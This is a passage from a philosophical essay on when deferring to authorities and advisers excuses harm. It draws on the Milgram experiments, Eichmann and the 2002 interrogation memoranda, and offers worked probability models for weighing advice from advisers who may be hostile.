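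Dolan (2019), in *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments cast doubt on his claims*, reports that Perry's team used 656 questionnaires. In this sample, 56% of participants defied the experimenter at some point, and those who believed the pain was real were two and a half times as likely to do so. According to Brannigan, Perry found that about half of the participants fully believed in the shocks and that two-thirds of these disobeyed. About 45% of the others must also have disobeyed for the total to reach 56%, so the figure of two and a half probably compares odds. Belief made a clear difference, but a third of those who were sure they were hurting a man still went on to the end.

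Milgram dismissed Murata's result because people who had behaved badly would naturally claim that they had seen through the deception. The objection is serious because participants reported their beliefs only afterwards, when those who had gone to 450 volts had the most to excuse. Doris, Niemi and Machery (2024), in *True believers*, argue that disbelief cannot easily explain how participants behaved. The same researchers report in Scientific American's *Milgram’s Infamous Shock Studies Still Hold Lessons for Confronting Authoritarianism* that obedient and disobedient participants expressed very similar levels of belief that the shocks were real. They also ask why people would have been so distressed by shocks they knew to be fake.

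Some of this disagreement may come from whom each team counts as a believer. Smeulers reports that 56.1% of participants fully believed the shocks were real, 24% thought they probably were, and 2.4% were sure they were not. Researchers who count only the first group as believers will find much more doubt than those who also count the second. Newer experiments by the neuroscientist Emilie Caspar, whose book McCauley (2025) reviews in *The Psychology of a New Obedience Paradigm*, avoid the problem by using real shocks, but those shocks have to be mild.

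Interviews that the experimenter recorded right after the sessions suggest that many participants had relied on him. *New analysis suggests most Milgram participants realised the "obedience experiments" were not really dangerous* (Jarrett, 2017) describes a study of 91 of these interviews by Matthew Hollander and Jason Turowetz. Of the 46 participants who had obeyed to the end, 72% said at least once that the learner had not really been harmed. "If it was that serious you woulda stopped me," one of them told the experimenter. He may have believed the shocks were real, but he took the experimenter's willingness to continue as a sign that continuing was safe. This too may be an excuse he thought of afterwards, but it is a natural way to trust an expert.

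In later variations the learner also shouted and screamed, and trusting the experimenter became harder to justify as the session went on. *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* (Petrova, 2026) describes David Kaposi and David Sumeghy's study of 136 recordings. For each shock, participants had to complete five steps, such as announcing the voltage and reading out the correct answer. None of the obedient participants completed all five steps every time. They broke the procedure in 48.4% of their shock sequences, compared with 30.6% for participants who eventually refused. Their most common lapse was to read out the next question while the learner was screaming, so he could not have heard it. The experimenter rarely corrected them.

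The recordings do not show why people did this, and many may have panicked. But a participant who trusted the experimenter to run a careful study of memory could have noticed that nobody was studying memory any more.

### Eichmann at the Wannsee Conference

According to Brannigan, Milgram's model for his obedient participants was Adolf Eichmann, the SS officer who organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps. At his trial in Jerusalem in 1961, Eichmann said he had only followed orders. The political philosopher Hannah Arendt reported on the trial and gave a subtler account of his conscience in *Eichmann in Jerusalem* (1963).

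On January 20, 1942, fifteen men, most of them senior officials, met at a villa on the Wannsee, a lake in Berlin, to coordinate what they called the final solution. Reinhard Heydrich chaired the meeting, and Eichmann prepared the minutes. Arendt reports that Eichmann claimed to have had some doubts until then about so violent a solution. Heydrich had expected the civil servants to raise difficulties, but they were enthusiastic. Eichmann looked up to such people, and he said that their approval made him feel like Pontius Pilate, free of all guilt, because he didn't think it was his place to judge what they had agreed to.

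The officials had not misled Eichmann about what would happen to the deportees. By his own account, Heydrich had told him months earlier that Hitler had ordered the extermination of the Jews. So if the meeting eased his conscience, it did so by persuading him that mass murder was permissible, or at least that the decision was not his to question. The officials' approval was poor evidence for this by Goldman's test for agreement, because they served a regime that rewarded zeal and punished dissent, and would have approved whether the policy was right or wrong.

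The philosopher Bettina Stangneth argues in *Eichmann Before Jerusalem* (2011) that Eichmann pretended to the court that he had been an obedient subordinate. She studied his writings from Argentina, where he hid after the war, and the interviews he gave there in 1957 to Willem Sassen, a Dutch former member of the SS. Eichmann told Sassen's circle that he had been an idealist who thought about what he was doing, and he regretted that the Nazis had not killed more Jews.

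Eichmann had a motive to perform both for the court, which could hang him, and for old Nazis in Argentina, who could admire him. Arendt knew some of the Argentine material and thought he was prone to boasting. But Stangneth drew on far more of it than Arendt had seen, and it fits Eichmann's conduct better than his defence in court does. When Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, wanted to stop the deportations from Hungary in late 1944, Eichmann resisted. Arendt explained this as loyalty to Hitler's wishes. Even on her explanation, he would not do just anything a superior approved.

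Stangneth's evidence therefore makes it unlikely that respectable colleagues led a reluctant Eichmann astray. It is weaker evidence against Arendt's claim that he was thoughtless, because she meant that he could not look at anything from another person's point of view, and a committed Nazi can have that failing as easily as a clerk.

### The interrogation memoranda of 2002

Under American law, torture is a crime only if the person *specifically intends* to cause severe pain or suffering, and mental suffering counts only if it involves "prolonged mental harm". On July 13, 2002, the lawyer John Yoo, writing from the Office of the Deputy Assistant Attorney General (2002), told the CIA's acting general counsel how someone could show that he lacked this intent. Bybee (2002), in *Standards of Conduct for Interrogation under 18 U.S.C. §§ 2340-2340A*, set out the argument more fully on August 1:

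1. To commit torture by causing mental suffering, a person must intend prolonged mental harm.
2. A person who honestly believes that his acts will not cause such harm does not intend it.
3. He can show that he believed this by surveying professional literature, consulting experts or reviewing past experience.
4. Honest belief of this kind is a complete defence.

The memorandum adds that a good-faith belief "need not be a reasonable one", although it warns that juries seldom accept that anyone held an unreasonable belief. It also argues that physical pain is severe enough for torture only if it is as intense as the pain of a serious injury, such as organ failure. Accepting this legal claim would not help an interrogator judge how much he was going to hurt a prisoner.

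In a second, classified memorandum of the same date, Bybee (2002) applied this argument to methods the CIA proposed to use. He limited his advice to the facts the agency had given him, and said that its "due diligence" on the methods' effects strengthened the case that its interrogators would lack the intent to torture. Yet he recorded that the agency's literature review had found "no empirical data" on the use of the procedures, with an exception that censors blacked out in one released copy. Finding no data leaves the question open, just as the lack of a good measure of infants' pain did not show that surgery was painless for them.

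The CIA also relied on two psychologists, contractors who had previously worked on a programme that trained American service members to withstand capture. According to a report by the Senate Intelligence Committee (2014), they helped to design the CIA's interrogation programme, conducted interrogations and assessed prisoners' mental state, and the agency paid their company $81 million. Experience from the training programme was weak evidence about prisoners, because the trainees knew the exercise would soon end and that their instructors did not want to injure them.

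So the lawyers relied on facts from the agency, the agency relied partly on psychologists who had proposed the methods, and interrogators could cite all of them. The psychologists' profession was not much of a check either. In 2015 an independent review commissioned by the American Psychological Association found that some of the association's officials had colluded with Defense Department officials to keep its ethical guidance on interrogation loose. Some of those the review criticised reject its findings.

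The Office of Professional Responsibility, which investigates misconduct by Justice Department lawyers, concluded in July 2009 that the memoranda were not "thorough, objective or candid legal advice" and that Yoo and Bybee had committed professional misconduct. It also found that the flaws in the first memorandum consistently favoured a permissive reading of the law. If six unrelated mistakes are each equally likely to favour either side, the chance that all six favour permission is only 1 in 64. The lawyers may have been eager to help their client less than a year after the attacks of September 11, or may already have believed that presidents have very broad powers in war, so the pattern doesn't show that they wanted prisoners to suffer.

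David Margolis, a senior official in the department, rejected the finding of misconduct in January 2010. He thought the investigators had not shown that the lawyers broke a known and unambiguous duty. But he found that Yoo and Bybee had shown poor judgement by overstating how certain their conclusions were and saying too little about the arguments against them. The department had already replaced the first memorandum in December 2004.

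The legal scholars Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule defended the first memorandum as a dispassionate legal analysis that properly left morality aside. If they are right, nobody should have read it as moral advice. An interrogator who thought "the lawyers say it is all right" would have mistaken an answer about criminal liability for an answer about whether the act was morally permissible.

### Rosen on ignorance as an excuse

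Each of these agents might say that he acted in ignorance. Rosen (2003), in *Culpability and Ignorance*, defends the principle that a person who acts from ignorance is to blame only if he is to blame for being ignorant. Rosen applies this to moral ignorance as well as to ignorance of facts. Harman (2011), in *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?*, explains how he gets from there to a surprising conclusion:

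1. Someone who does wrong in ignorance is to blame only if she is to blame for the ignorance.
2. She is to blame for the ignorance only if she earlier failed to take the care that morality required, such as asking questions or stopping to think.
3. That failure was itself something she did either knowingly or in ignorance. If she did it in ignorance, the same questions apply to it.
4. Therefore, all blame goes back to something that a person did while knowing that she should not.

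Rosen expects only modest care. In *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance* (Rosen, 1999), a walker called Ed strays onto private land. He is not to blame if he watched for signs but missed them, even though he could have checked his whole route in the municipal records. By the same standard, a parent in 1985 who trusted surgeons to treat her baby's pain properly was not to blame.

Rosen's example of moral ignorance is a lord in ancient Sumer who buys and sells slaves. He knows that they suffer, but nobody around him has ever suggested that slavery is wrong, and only a moral genius would have worked that out. Rosen condemns what the lord does but thinks it would be unreasonable to blame him for it.

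Milgram's participants showed ordinary care at the start when they believed a Yale scientist who said the shocks would cause no permanent tissue damage. Once the learner fell silent, ordinary care required at least looking into the next room. But if a participant was too flustered to think of looking, Rosen's argument excuses him unless he was to blame for something earlier. Many participants did not have this excuse, because they seem to have thought they ought to stop. They sweated, trembled and groaned, and one businessman muttered "Oh God, let's stop it" but obeyed to the end. For Rosen, someone who acts against his own judgement is the clearest case of a person to blame, unless the pressure on him was a separate excuse.

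Rosen's view makes Eichmann easier to blame if he had a doubt than if he never had one, which seems perverse. If he had a real doubt before the Wannsee Conference and let his colleagues' approval silence it, as Arendt reports, he may have known that he was avoiding a question he ought to face, and he would then be to blame. But if he was the sincere fanatic whom Stangneth describes, his accusers have to find some earlier point at which he knowingly neglected his conscience. There may well have been one, because unlike the Sumerian lord, he grew up among people who taught that murder was wrong, and he had heard the case against what he was doing.

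An interrogator's excuse depends on whether he took ordinary care to find out about lasting harm. American law later adopted a similar test in the Detainee Treatment Act of 2005, which gives officials a defence if they did not know that a practice was unlawful and a person of ordinary sense and understanding would not have known either. Good-faith reliance on a lawyer's advice is an important factor, but not a decisive one. The act is stricter than Bybee's first memorandum, under which an honest belief was enough even if it was unreasonable.

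### Harman on moral ignorance

Harman accepts that ignorance of facts can excuse people. If Anne puts cyanide in Bill's coffee because she blamelessly believes it is sugar, she is not to blame for poisoning him. But Harman denies that moral ignorance excuses in the same way. On her view, many people are to blame for acts they believe are permissible, even if they formed that belief carefully.

Some of Harman's objections weaken Rosen's argument even for ignorance of facts. In one example, Alice puts a white powder in Bob's coffee, thinking it equally likely to be sugar or cyanide. She is ignorant, since she doesn't know that it is cyanide, but she is plainly to blame for poisoning Bob, however she came to be unsure. Harman concludes that cases like Anne's suggest at most that a false belief can excuse, not that being unsure can.

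Harman also discusses a doctor who forgets to check a patient's chart and prescribes a drug the patient is allergic to. The doctor does not believe that she may skip the chart, so no such false belief excuses her. Harman draws another objection from Michelle Moody-Adams, who points out that people often avoid learning that a practice is wrong because they profit from it. A slaveholder in a society with active abolitionists may stay away from their meetings for this reason without recognising his motive. In that case, Rosen could not say that he knowingly neglected his duty to think.

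Harman's view gives a simpler verdict on Eichmann. He knew that the people on the trains would die, and his belief that this was right is no excuse, whether he got it from his colleagues or held it all along. Participants who thought that science justified hurting the learner against his will would also be to blame. Those who were convinced that the shocks were fake could be excused by that factual belief, since they thought they were hurting no one. Blame therefore depends heavily on whether Perry's team or Doris and colleagues are right about what participants believed.

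An interrogator could be excused for causing lasting harm if he had sincerely and carefully concluded that there would be none. That belief would not excuse the suffering he saw, nor would thinking that such suffering was permissible.

Rosen would object that this is too hard on people like the Sumerian lord, who could hardly have discovered his mistake. The disagreement is partly about what people are blamed for. If they are blamed for not doing what could reasonably be expected of them, the lord has a good defense. He doesn't have one if they are blamed for caring too little about the suffering they cause, because he could see the suffering and carried on. Harman's view seems better for Eichmann and Rosen's for the lord, perhaps because Eichmann had heard so many objections, which counts against him even by Rosen's standard of care.

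On both views, someone who defers to an expert can be excused if the expert wrongly assured them that an act would not hurt anyone. If the expert wrongly assured them that the hurt was justified, only Rosen's view excuses them, and even he would ask what they did to check that claim.

### Guerrero's duty of caution

The philosopher Alexander Guerrero also criticises Rosen, in *Don't Know, Don't Kill* (2007). He argues that how much morality requires a person to investigate depends on what she will use her belief to justify. Someone who wants to borrow a mug can rely on a casual "she won't mind", but someone who wants to give a stranger 450 volts needs a much better assurance. Guerrero adds that a person who knows she doesn't know whether a creature has significant moral status is to blame for killing it, unless she believes something of great moral importance compels her to. The same caution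 seems right whenever someone may be suffering a grave wrong.

Alice shows why doubt is a poor excuse when the stakes are high. A participant who was 80% sure that the shocks were fake still thought there was a one-in-five chance that he was torturing a man, and stopping would only have meant an awkward conversation and lost data for the experimenter. According to Smeulers's figures, only 2.4% of participants were sure that the shocks were fake. Perry's discovery that many had doubts makes their conduct less cruel, but it excuses fewer of them than it may seem to, because most doubters still took the risk of hurting someone.

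The interrogators' defenders could appeal to Guerrero's exception, since officials feared another attack and believed that prisoners knew about it. But the exception would not excuse the officials from investigating. The more suffering they were prepared to cause, the better their evidence had to be that the methods were necessary and would do no lasting harm, and the agency had found almost no data on the methods' effects. The demand for caution is least relevant to Eichmann, who had no doubts about the facts. Any moral doubts he had should have stopped him, because nothing of moral importance compelled him to arrange deportations.

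Caution can also do harm. A parent who refused every operation until she was certain about her baby's pain might let the baby die. Guerrero's principle works best when the agent can simply hold back, as Milgram's participants could.

### Asking to find out and asking to be covered

An adviser's word can excuse an agent only if it gave her reason to believe her act was harmless and that belief guided what she did. An adviser who would have cleared the act even if it were harmful gave her no such reason, and the belief did not guide her if she would have gone ahead whatever the adviser said. In either case, she can cite the consultation in her defence, but it does not excuse her.

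If a person picks an adviser who would probably warn her about a harmful act, and she would heed the warning, she is consulting to find out whether the act is harmful. If she mainly wants to be able to say later that she asked, she is consulting to protect herself from blame. She can have both motives. A surgeon may ask a colleague for a second opinion both to learn something and to have it on file, which is fine as long as the colleague's answer could stop the operation.

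A person can easily cover herself by asking advisers until one approves. Suppose an act is as likely to be harmful as harmless, and each adviser judges it correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others. If she asks one adviser and he clears the act, the chance of harm falls from 50% to 20%. If she is willing to ask up to five and stops at the first clearance, she will get one for 67% of harmful acts and nearly all harmless ones. Someone who hears only that "an expert approved it" should then put the chance of harm at 40%. But if four advisers warned her before the fifth cleared the act, she should be over 98% sure that it is harmful.

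Someone who wants cover for a harmful act can get it from a single honest adviser by controlling what he hears. Bybee's second memorandum was only as reliable as the facts that the CIA supplied. The agency's lawyer had also learned, more than two weeks earlier, which steps would later count as evidence of good faith. A careful lawyer would also tell a client to look for evidence of harm before acting, so this doesn't prove that the consultation was a sham. But an agency that wanted to know whether its methods were harmful would have asked psychologists with no part in the programme, and would have treated the lack of data as a reason to wait. Interrogators who only received the approval had not chosen the advisers or the facts, so their reliance on it is easier to excuse than that of the officials who arranged it.

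Someone who chooses an adviser to avoid an unwelcome answer commits what the philosopher Holly Smith calls a *benighting act*, a wrong that leaves a person ignorant when she later acts. Philosophers disagree about whether she is to blame only for the benighting act or also for the harm that follows, but either way her ignorance does not show that she did nothing wrong.

An authority's offer to take responsibility is a weaker excuse, because the authority isn't even claiming that the act is harmless. Smeulers cites research by the psychologist Jerry Burger in which only 12.2% of people who obeyed to the end expressed any responsibility for the learner's fate, compared with 66.7% of those who stopped early. The obedient may have felt relieved that the experimenter would answer for what happened, but his willingness to do so gave them no evidence about whether the learner was being hurt. More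 than one person can be fully to blame for the same harm, as when an adviser lies and an agent is glad to believe the lie.

If the newcomer to the office asks Ross in good faith whether she may mention Dana's late husband in a speech, and Ross lies, most of the blame is his. Rosen would say that the newcomer should regret hurting Dana but not feel guilty, and that Dana is morally obliged to forgive her. An obligation seems too much to ask of someone in distress, though Dana would have little reason to resent her. The newcomer would be more to blame if Dana's sister had already told her to leave the husband out, and she had gone to Ross because she liked the speech as it was.

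## Choosing what to do when no source is fully trusted

The newcomer has to finish her speech by Friday and is unlikely to find an adviser she trusts completely before then. Ross may be hostile, Dana's sister may be overprotective, and the newcomer herself may be biased because she likes the speech as it is. She can still choose reasonably by weighing how likely the speech is to hurt Dana and what is at stake on each side.

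### How much risk is worth taking

Suppose an act brings a benefit *B* if it is harmless and a loss *H* if it is harmful, while holding back brings neither. If *p* is the chance of harm, acting does more good than harm on average when (1 − *p*)*B* > *pH*, which means

*p* < *B*/(*B* + *H*).

Before consulting Ross, the newcomer thought her joke had a 30% chance of being harmful. If a laugh is worth 1 unit and humiliating someone does 9 units of harm, she should tell the joke only if the chance of harm is below 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. If there is a 10% chance that Ross is hostile, his approval lowers the chance of harm to 9.1%, so she should tell it. If there is a 30% chance that he is hostile, his approval lowers the chance of harm only to 20.1%, which is still too high. The decision changes when the chance that he is hostile is about 12%, so she only needs to judge whether it is above or below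 that.

Guerrero's duty of caution fits this rule, because the threshold falls as the possible harm gets worse. If *H* were 99, the threshold would be 1%. Even after advice from someone who is certainly honest and right 90% of the time, the remaining risk of 4.5% would be too high.

Doctors use the same reasoning. *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) gives a formula for how probable a disease must be before a doctor should treat a patient who may not have it. If *B* is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and *H* is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't, the doctor should treat when the probability of disease is above 1/(1 + *B*/*H*). This is the newcomer's rule in reverse, since the probability that the patient is healthy must then be below *B*/(*B* + *H*).

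Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, add the patient's own values to the threshold for treatment. They discuss drugs that prevent blood clots from recurring but can cause serious bleeding. Suppose such a drug prevents 80% of recurrences and causes serious bleeding in 2% of patients. A patient who minds a bleed and a clot equally should take it if her risk of another clot is above 2.5% (0.02/0.8). If she minds a bleed twice as much, the threshold rises to 5%. Her doctor can learn the rates from trials but has to ask her how much she minds each outcome.

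The newcomer likewise needs to know how much the joke would hurt Dana, not how much it would hurt the newcomer in Dana's place. *H* is what Dana loses if the joke does hurt her, so the newcomer shouldn't lower it because she thinks hurt is unlikely. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn about this kind of double counting, in which the same uncertainty enters both the probability and the size of the loss. If the newcomer thinks "Dana probably won't mind, so call it 3 instead of 9", and then multiplies the 3 by a small chance of harm, she has discounted the harm twice.

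### Asking several advisers

The newcomer could consult three people instead of one. Suppose each has a 0.3 chance of being hostile, independently of the other two. Of 10,000 jokes like hers, 3,000 are harmful and 7,000 are harmless. All three advisers will clear about 152 of the harmful jokes and about 1,750 of the harmless ones. If all three clear her joke, the chance that it is harmful is therefore 152/1,902, or 8.0%, and she can tell it.

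Now suppose the three are close allies, so either all of them are hostile or none is. The chance that they are hostile is still 0.3, and if they are honest they still make mistakes independently. All three will clear about 902 of the harmful jokes and 3,572 of the harmless ones. That leaves a 20.2% chance that a joke they all clear is harmful, so the newcomer would have done just as well to ask Ross alone.

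| Number of advisers, all clearing the joke | Chance of harm if their allegiances are independent | Chance of harm if they share one allegiance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.1% | 20.1% |
| 2 | 12.9% | 18.8% |
| 3 | 8.0% | 20.2% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 34.5% |

If ten allies all say the joke is harmless, she is worse off than the 30% she started with. Ten honest people who judge separately will all recognise a harmless joke only about 35% of the time, because at least one of them usually makes a mistake, while ten enemies who have agreed on a lie will always give the same answer. Independence therefore matters more than number, and a close-knit group that never disagrees should make her uneasy.

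Dana may do better still with one adviser who leans toward warning. Suppose there is an even chance that her sister is so protective that she would warn against any joke, and that otherwise she is honest and right 90% of the time. If her sister clears the joke, she can't be overprotective, so the chance of harm falls from 30% to 4.5%, which is lower than it would be after three independent clearances from people like Ross. A warning from her sister would be much less informative, since it would raise the chance of harm only from 30% to 42.5%.

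Advisers can also be wrong together even if they aren't allies and have never met. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that people's judgements tend to be right or wrong together when they share evidence, concepts or distractions. If the shared evidence points the right way in 80% of cases and the wrong way in the rest, the majority of even a huge group will be right only about 80% of the time. A parent in the 1980s who consulted twenty doctors could still, in effect, have been relying on the same few early studies of newborns.

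People often find one expert cited repeatedly almost as convincing as several experts who agree. In *The Illusion of Consensus*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) gave 240 Americans invented news articles about whether Japan's economy would keep improving. Some read one article on each side. Others read one pessimistic article and four optimistic ones, which cited either four different experts or the same expert each time. Those who saw four experts were 15 points more confident of improvement, on a 100-point scale, than people who read one article on each side. Those who saw one expert four times were 13 points more confident. Most of them could pick out the expert's name afterwards, so they had not simply overlooked the repetition. In a further experiment, people made the same mistake immediately after saying that agreement between separate sources is more believable.

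More repetition seems to make people warier. In *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus* (2025), Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues showed people invented social media posts about genetically modified crops. The first four posts on one side raised confidence by similar amounts whether they cited one expert or several. As the number rose to ten, confidence kept growing only among people who saw different experts. The newcomer will rarely hear from ten people, so she should ask each person she does hear from how they know, since she has only one opinion if they all heard it from Ross.

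### When heeding a warning hurts someone

With *B* at 1 and *H* at 9, the newcomer should heed almost any warning about her joke, and she can do so without believing it. Even if there is a 0.3 chance that Ross is hostile, the chance of harm after he warns her is 42%, far above the threshold, and if the warning is false she loses only one laugh.

Condolences are different because staying silent can also hurt. Suppose Ross warns the newcomer that Dana finds condolences painful. If they would in fact comfort Dana, silence would leave her feeling abandoned, so *B* might be as large as *H*, which would put the threshold at 50%. Assume again that the chance of harm was 30% before Ross spoke. If there is a 30% chance that he is hostile, his warning raises the chance of harm to only 42%, so the newcomer should still offer her condolences. If there is a 10% chance that he is hostile, the chance of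 harm rises to 65%, so she should hold back.

Cases involving medicine and honesty are harder. Doctors who withheld opioids from newborns were partly heeding a true warning that the drugs can impair breathing, and babies suffered as a result. Or suppose a son tells a doctor that his father couldn't bear to hear he is dying. The son may be right, but he may also want to keep his father from changing his will. If the doctor trusts him and says nothing, the father loses the chance to settle his affairs and say goodbye, and he will never know he lost it. In such cases a warning amounts to a clearance for staying silent, so the doctor should demand the evidence she would want for any other clearance. She could start by asking the father how much he wants to know.

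### Tests of good will

Because so much depends on the chance that Ross is hostile, the newcomer should look for signs of it. She can start by asking who gains if his advice is wrong. If Ross wants Dana's job, he gains from a speech that makes Dana break down in front of the directors. But he may hide his ambition, and someone who enjoys cruelty gains nothing an outsider could see. Many honest advisers, such as the psychologist who sells courses, also have something to gain.

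She can ask for his reasons. In *How to know who's trustworthy*, the philosopher T. Ryan Byerly recommends looking for people who share their thinking openly, rephrase what you didn't understand, attend to your particular situation, don't rush to an answer and, above all, care whether you come to understand things. He contrasts them with people who enjoy seeing others confused, and with "social vigilantes", who mainly want everyone to share their views. To spot a vigilante, Byerly suggests noticing whether someone is pleased whenever you make progress or only when he has changed your mind. This test is useful with an opinionated friend but less useful against a patient enemy, who can act pleased and give excellent reasons with one false premise. Reasons help most when they include something she can check, such as "she left the room when Tom mentioned him in March".

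A good adviser should not mind if she gets a second opinion. Ross can fake this by sending her to his friends, so she should choose the second adviser herself. He should also be willing for her to ask Dana, or someone close to Dana. This is harder to fake because he can't control the answer, but he can discredit it in advance by saying, "She'll tell you it's fine, she always does," which might be true. An adviser may also have honest reasons to discourage her from asking, since the question itself may hurt Dana.

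For these reasons, failing such a test is usually stronger evidence than passing it. Suppose that 95% of honest advisers would let her ask Dana, and so would half of hostile ones. If Ross objects, the chance that he is hostile rises from 30% to 81%. If he agrees, it falls only to 18%, and his clearance would still leave a 13% chance of harm. Passing a second, unrelated test of the same strength would lower the chance that he is hostile to 11%, just low enough to justify telling the joke. But a hostile adviser clever enough to fake one test will probably fake the other, so the second pass may add little. As in Sobel's model, good behaviour is the strongest evidence when a hostile adviser would have had to give up something he wanted.

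In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier proposes a test of the relationship rather than the adviser. She asks what each person relies on in the other, and whether it would survive if the other knew it was being relied on. Her main example is a husband who trusts his wife with their children's upbringing. If he relies on her love for the children, telling her so will probably strengthen that love. If he relies on her fear of his revenge, she will look for ways to escape his power once she realises this. Baier considers that kind of trust morally bad, as well as trust that lasts only because the wife conceals her breaches of it.

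Applying the test to Ross means looking at what he needs from the newcomer. He could say openly that he relies on her wish to be kind, but if he relies on her being too shy to speak to Dana, his influence would end once she understood that. She can make some use of the test by telling him why she is asking him. If she says, "I'm asking you because I don't dare ask her," he has the chance, if he is a friend, to say that Dana is easier to talk to than she looks.

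The newcomer can't use the test to detect a good liar, because she would have to know what he really relies on. Baier also admits that the test assumes a normal amount of pride. A horrendous relationship would pass if someone were told that the other person was exploiting her devotion and stayed just as devoted. Relying on fear or ignorance isn't always corrupt, either. People trust the police partly because criminals fear them, and they expect intelligence officers to keep secrets. Baier worries that she has considered only two people at a time, when each person's trust depends on a network of others. The newcomer can use that network, since someone in it may know Ross better than she does.

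### When the doubt is moral

Someone may know all the facts and still not know what to do. Vincent asks his friend for her opinion of his art, and she knows the truth will hurt him. Suppose she is 60% confident that she must answer a sincere question truthfully and 40% confident that she must not cause pain that does no good. The numbers below show how wrong each reply would be on each view.

| Reply to Vincent | Honesty view (60%) | Kindness view (40%) | Weighted average |
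|---|---|---|---|
| Says the work is amateurish | 0 | −20 | −8 |
| Says the work is excellent | −5 | 0 | −3 |
| Praises the colours, which she likes, and declines to judge the rest | −1 | −2 | −1.4 |

*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) compares several rules for such cases. Under *My Favourite Theory*, an agent should act on the moral theory she finds most likely, so Vincent's friend would say that his work is amateurish. Under *maximising expected choiceworthiness*, she should work out how strongly each theory favours or opposes each option, take the average weighted by her confidence in each theory, and choose the option with the highest average. She would then praise the colours. Both theories count this reply as slightly wrong, so she is certain to do something slightly wrong, but she avoids a 40% chance of doing something much worse.

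MacAskill and colleagues favour the averaging rule, which is how people usually handle factual uncertainty. They point out that an agent may not know whether her uncertainty is factual or moral. Someone who wonders whether a chicken is the sort of creature it is wrong to eat may not be able to say whether she is unsure about chickens or about ethics, and it would be odd if what she should eat depended on the answer. Enoch's argument for deferring considers only the risk of doing wrong, with other things equal. In Vincent's case other things are not equal, because the wrongs differ so much in seriousness.

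My Favourite Theory also gives different answers depending on how the agent divides up her theories. Suppose Vincent's friend realises that her honesty view is two views, one based on Vincent's right to the truth and the other on the value of trust between friends. Both still favour honesty in this case, and she gives each 30%. Her favourite theory is now the kindness view, at 40%, so under the rule she should call the work excellent, although nothing about Vincent or the art has changed. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson once defended a version of the rule meant to avoid this problem, but he later argued in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that it can lead someone through a series of choices that is worse than the opposite series according to every theory she takes seriously.

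The averaging rule also has a serious difficulty, because it requires a common scale for the two views and there is no established measure of how much dishonesty is as bad as a given amount of cruelty. *There is no such thing as expected moral choice-worthiness* (2023) even argues that, on minimal assumptions about what a moral theory is, the average is undefined. MacAskill and colleagues think that comparisons between theories are often meaningful, but they accept that people can dispute them and that the verdict may depend on which comparison an agent adopts.

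In Vincent's case the verdict is fairly robust, because praising the colours remains better than the blunt answer unless his friend has exaggerated the stakes on the kindness view more than twelvefold. The averaging rule seems the better guide in such cases, even if its numbers are rough. Where a small change of scale would reverse the verdict, the numbers add little to the friend's own judgement. An agent who cares only about preventing hurt has less trouble, because she can compare the hurt on both sides of most choices.

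### Finding out more before acting

Information is worth having only if it might change what the agent does, as MacAskill and colleagues emphasise. Its value is the difference between how well she can expect to do with it and without it. Without advice, the newcomer would keep her joke to herself and gain and lose nothing. If someone could tell her for certain whether it was harmless, she would have a 70% chance of gaining 1 unit and no risk of losing 9, so the answer would be worth 0.7 units.

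| Whom the newcomer asks | Value of the answer |
|---|---|
| Someone certain to know and tell the truth | 0.70 |
| An honest adviser who is right 90% of the time | 0.36 |
| Ross, with a 0.1 chance that he is hostile | 0.05 |
| Ross, with a 0.3 chance that he is hostile | 0 |
| Three independent advisers, each with a 0.3 chance of being hostile | 0.04 |

If there is a 0.3 chance that Ross is hostile, asking him would not help her, because she would stay silent whatever he said. Asking three such advisers would help only slightly. She would gain far more from a short, honest conversation with Dana's sister.

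Pauker and Kassirer used the same idea to decide when a doctor should order a test. The doctor should withhold treatment without testing if the disease is unlikely enough, treat without testing if it is likely enough, and test only in between. In the joke example, with a 0.1 chance that Ross is hostile, the newcomer should consult him if she thinks the chance of harm is between about 2.5% and 32%. Below that range she should tell the joke without consulting him, and above it she should drop the joke. With a 0.3 chance of hostility, the range shrinks to between 6% and 16%.

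Moral doubts can be worth investigating too. If Vincent's friend could find out which of her two views was correct, she would avoid the 1.4 units of wrong in her compromise. The answer can be worth far more when the stakes are larger. In an example from *Moral Uncertainty*, the head of a foundation has $10 million to spend on preventing malaria or getting hens out of cages. She is 99% sure that improving the hens' lives has no moral value, and gives a 1% chance to the view that keeping one hen out of a cage is worth a hundredth of a year of healthy human life. On those figures, preventing malaria is the better choice. But she should be willing to pay up to $3.7 million to learn for certain which view is right, because if the hens do matter, her money would do 38 times as much good helping them as preventing malaria.

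Further thought can't make anyone certain about ethics, so its true value would be lower. Waiting can also do harm. The newcomer loses nothing by saving her joke for next month, but Dana may need condolences this week.

If the agent can't find out by asking, she may be able to take a step that she can reverse. Suppose the newcomer wants to open each weekly meeting with a teasing toast to a colleague, and thinks there is a 20% chance that it would hurt Dana. Each toast gains 1 unit if it doesn't hurt Dana and loses 9 if it does. Committing to fifty weeks of toasts would lose 50 units on average. Trying it once, and continuing only if Dana wasn't hurt, would gain about 38 on average, because the loss would happen at most once. But this assumes that Dana would show she was hurt. If there were a 50% chance that she would hide it for all fifty weeks, the trial would lose about 6 units on average.

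A trial also tests Dana without her consent. It is usually better to start with the option that would hurt less if it were wrong. The café owner can take down the mermaid for a month while she asks around, and put it back if nobody minded. The newcomer can show her draft to Dana's sister, who can cut a sentence before Dana hears it.

### Judging advisers with poor judgement

A sceptic may object that the credentials problem returns here, because the agent still has to estimate how likely Ross is to be hostile, decide how bad it would be to humiliate Dana, and recognise an evasive answer.

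She does not need the same skill for all of them, though. Someone who can't tell which jokes hurt may still be able to find out that three colleagues are old friends, that they all heard a story from the same person, or that one of them has applied for Dana's job. She may also be able to get better figures from other people. Dana's sister can say how badly a joke about widowhood would hurt, even if she doesn't know whether Dana would take this joke to be about widowhood.

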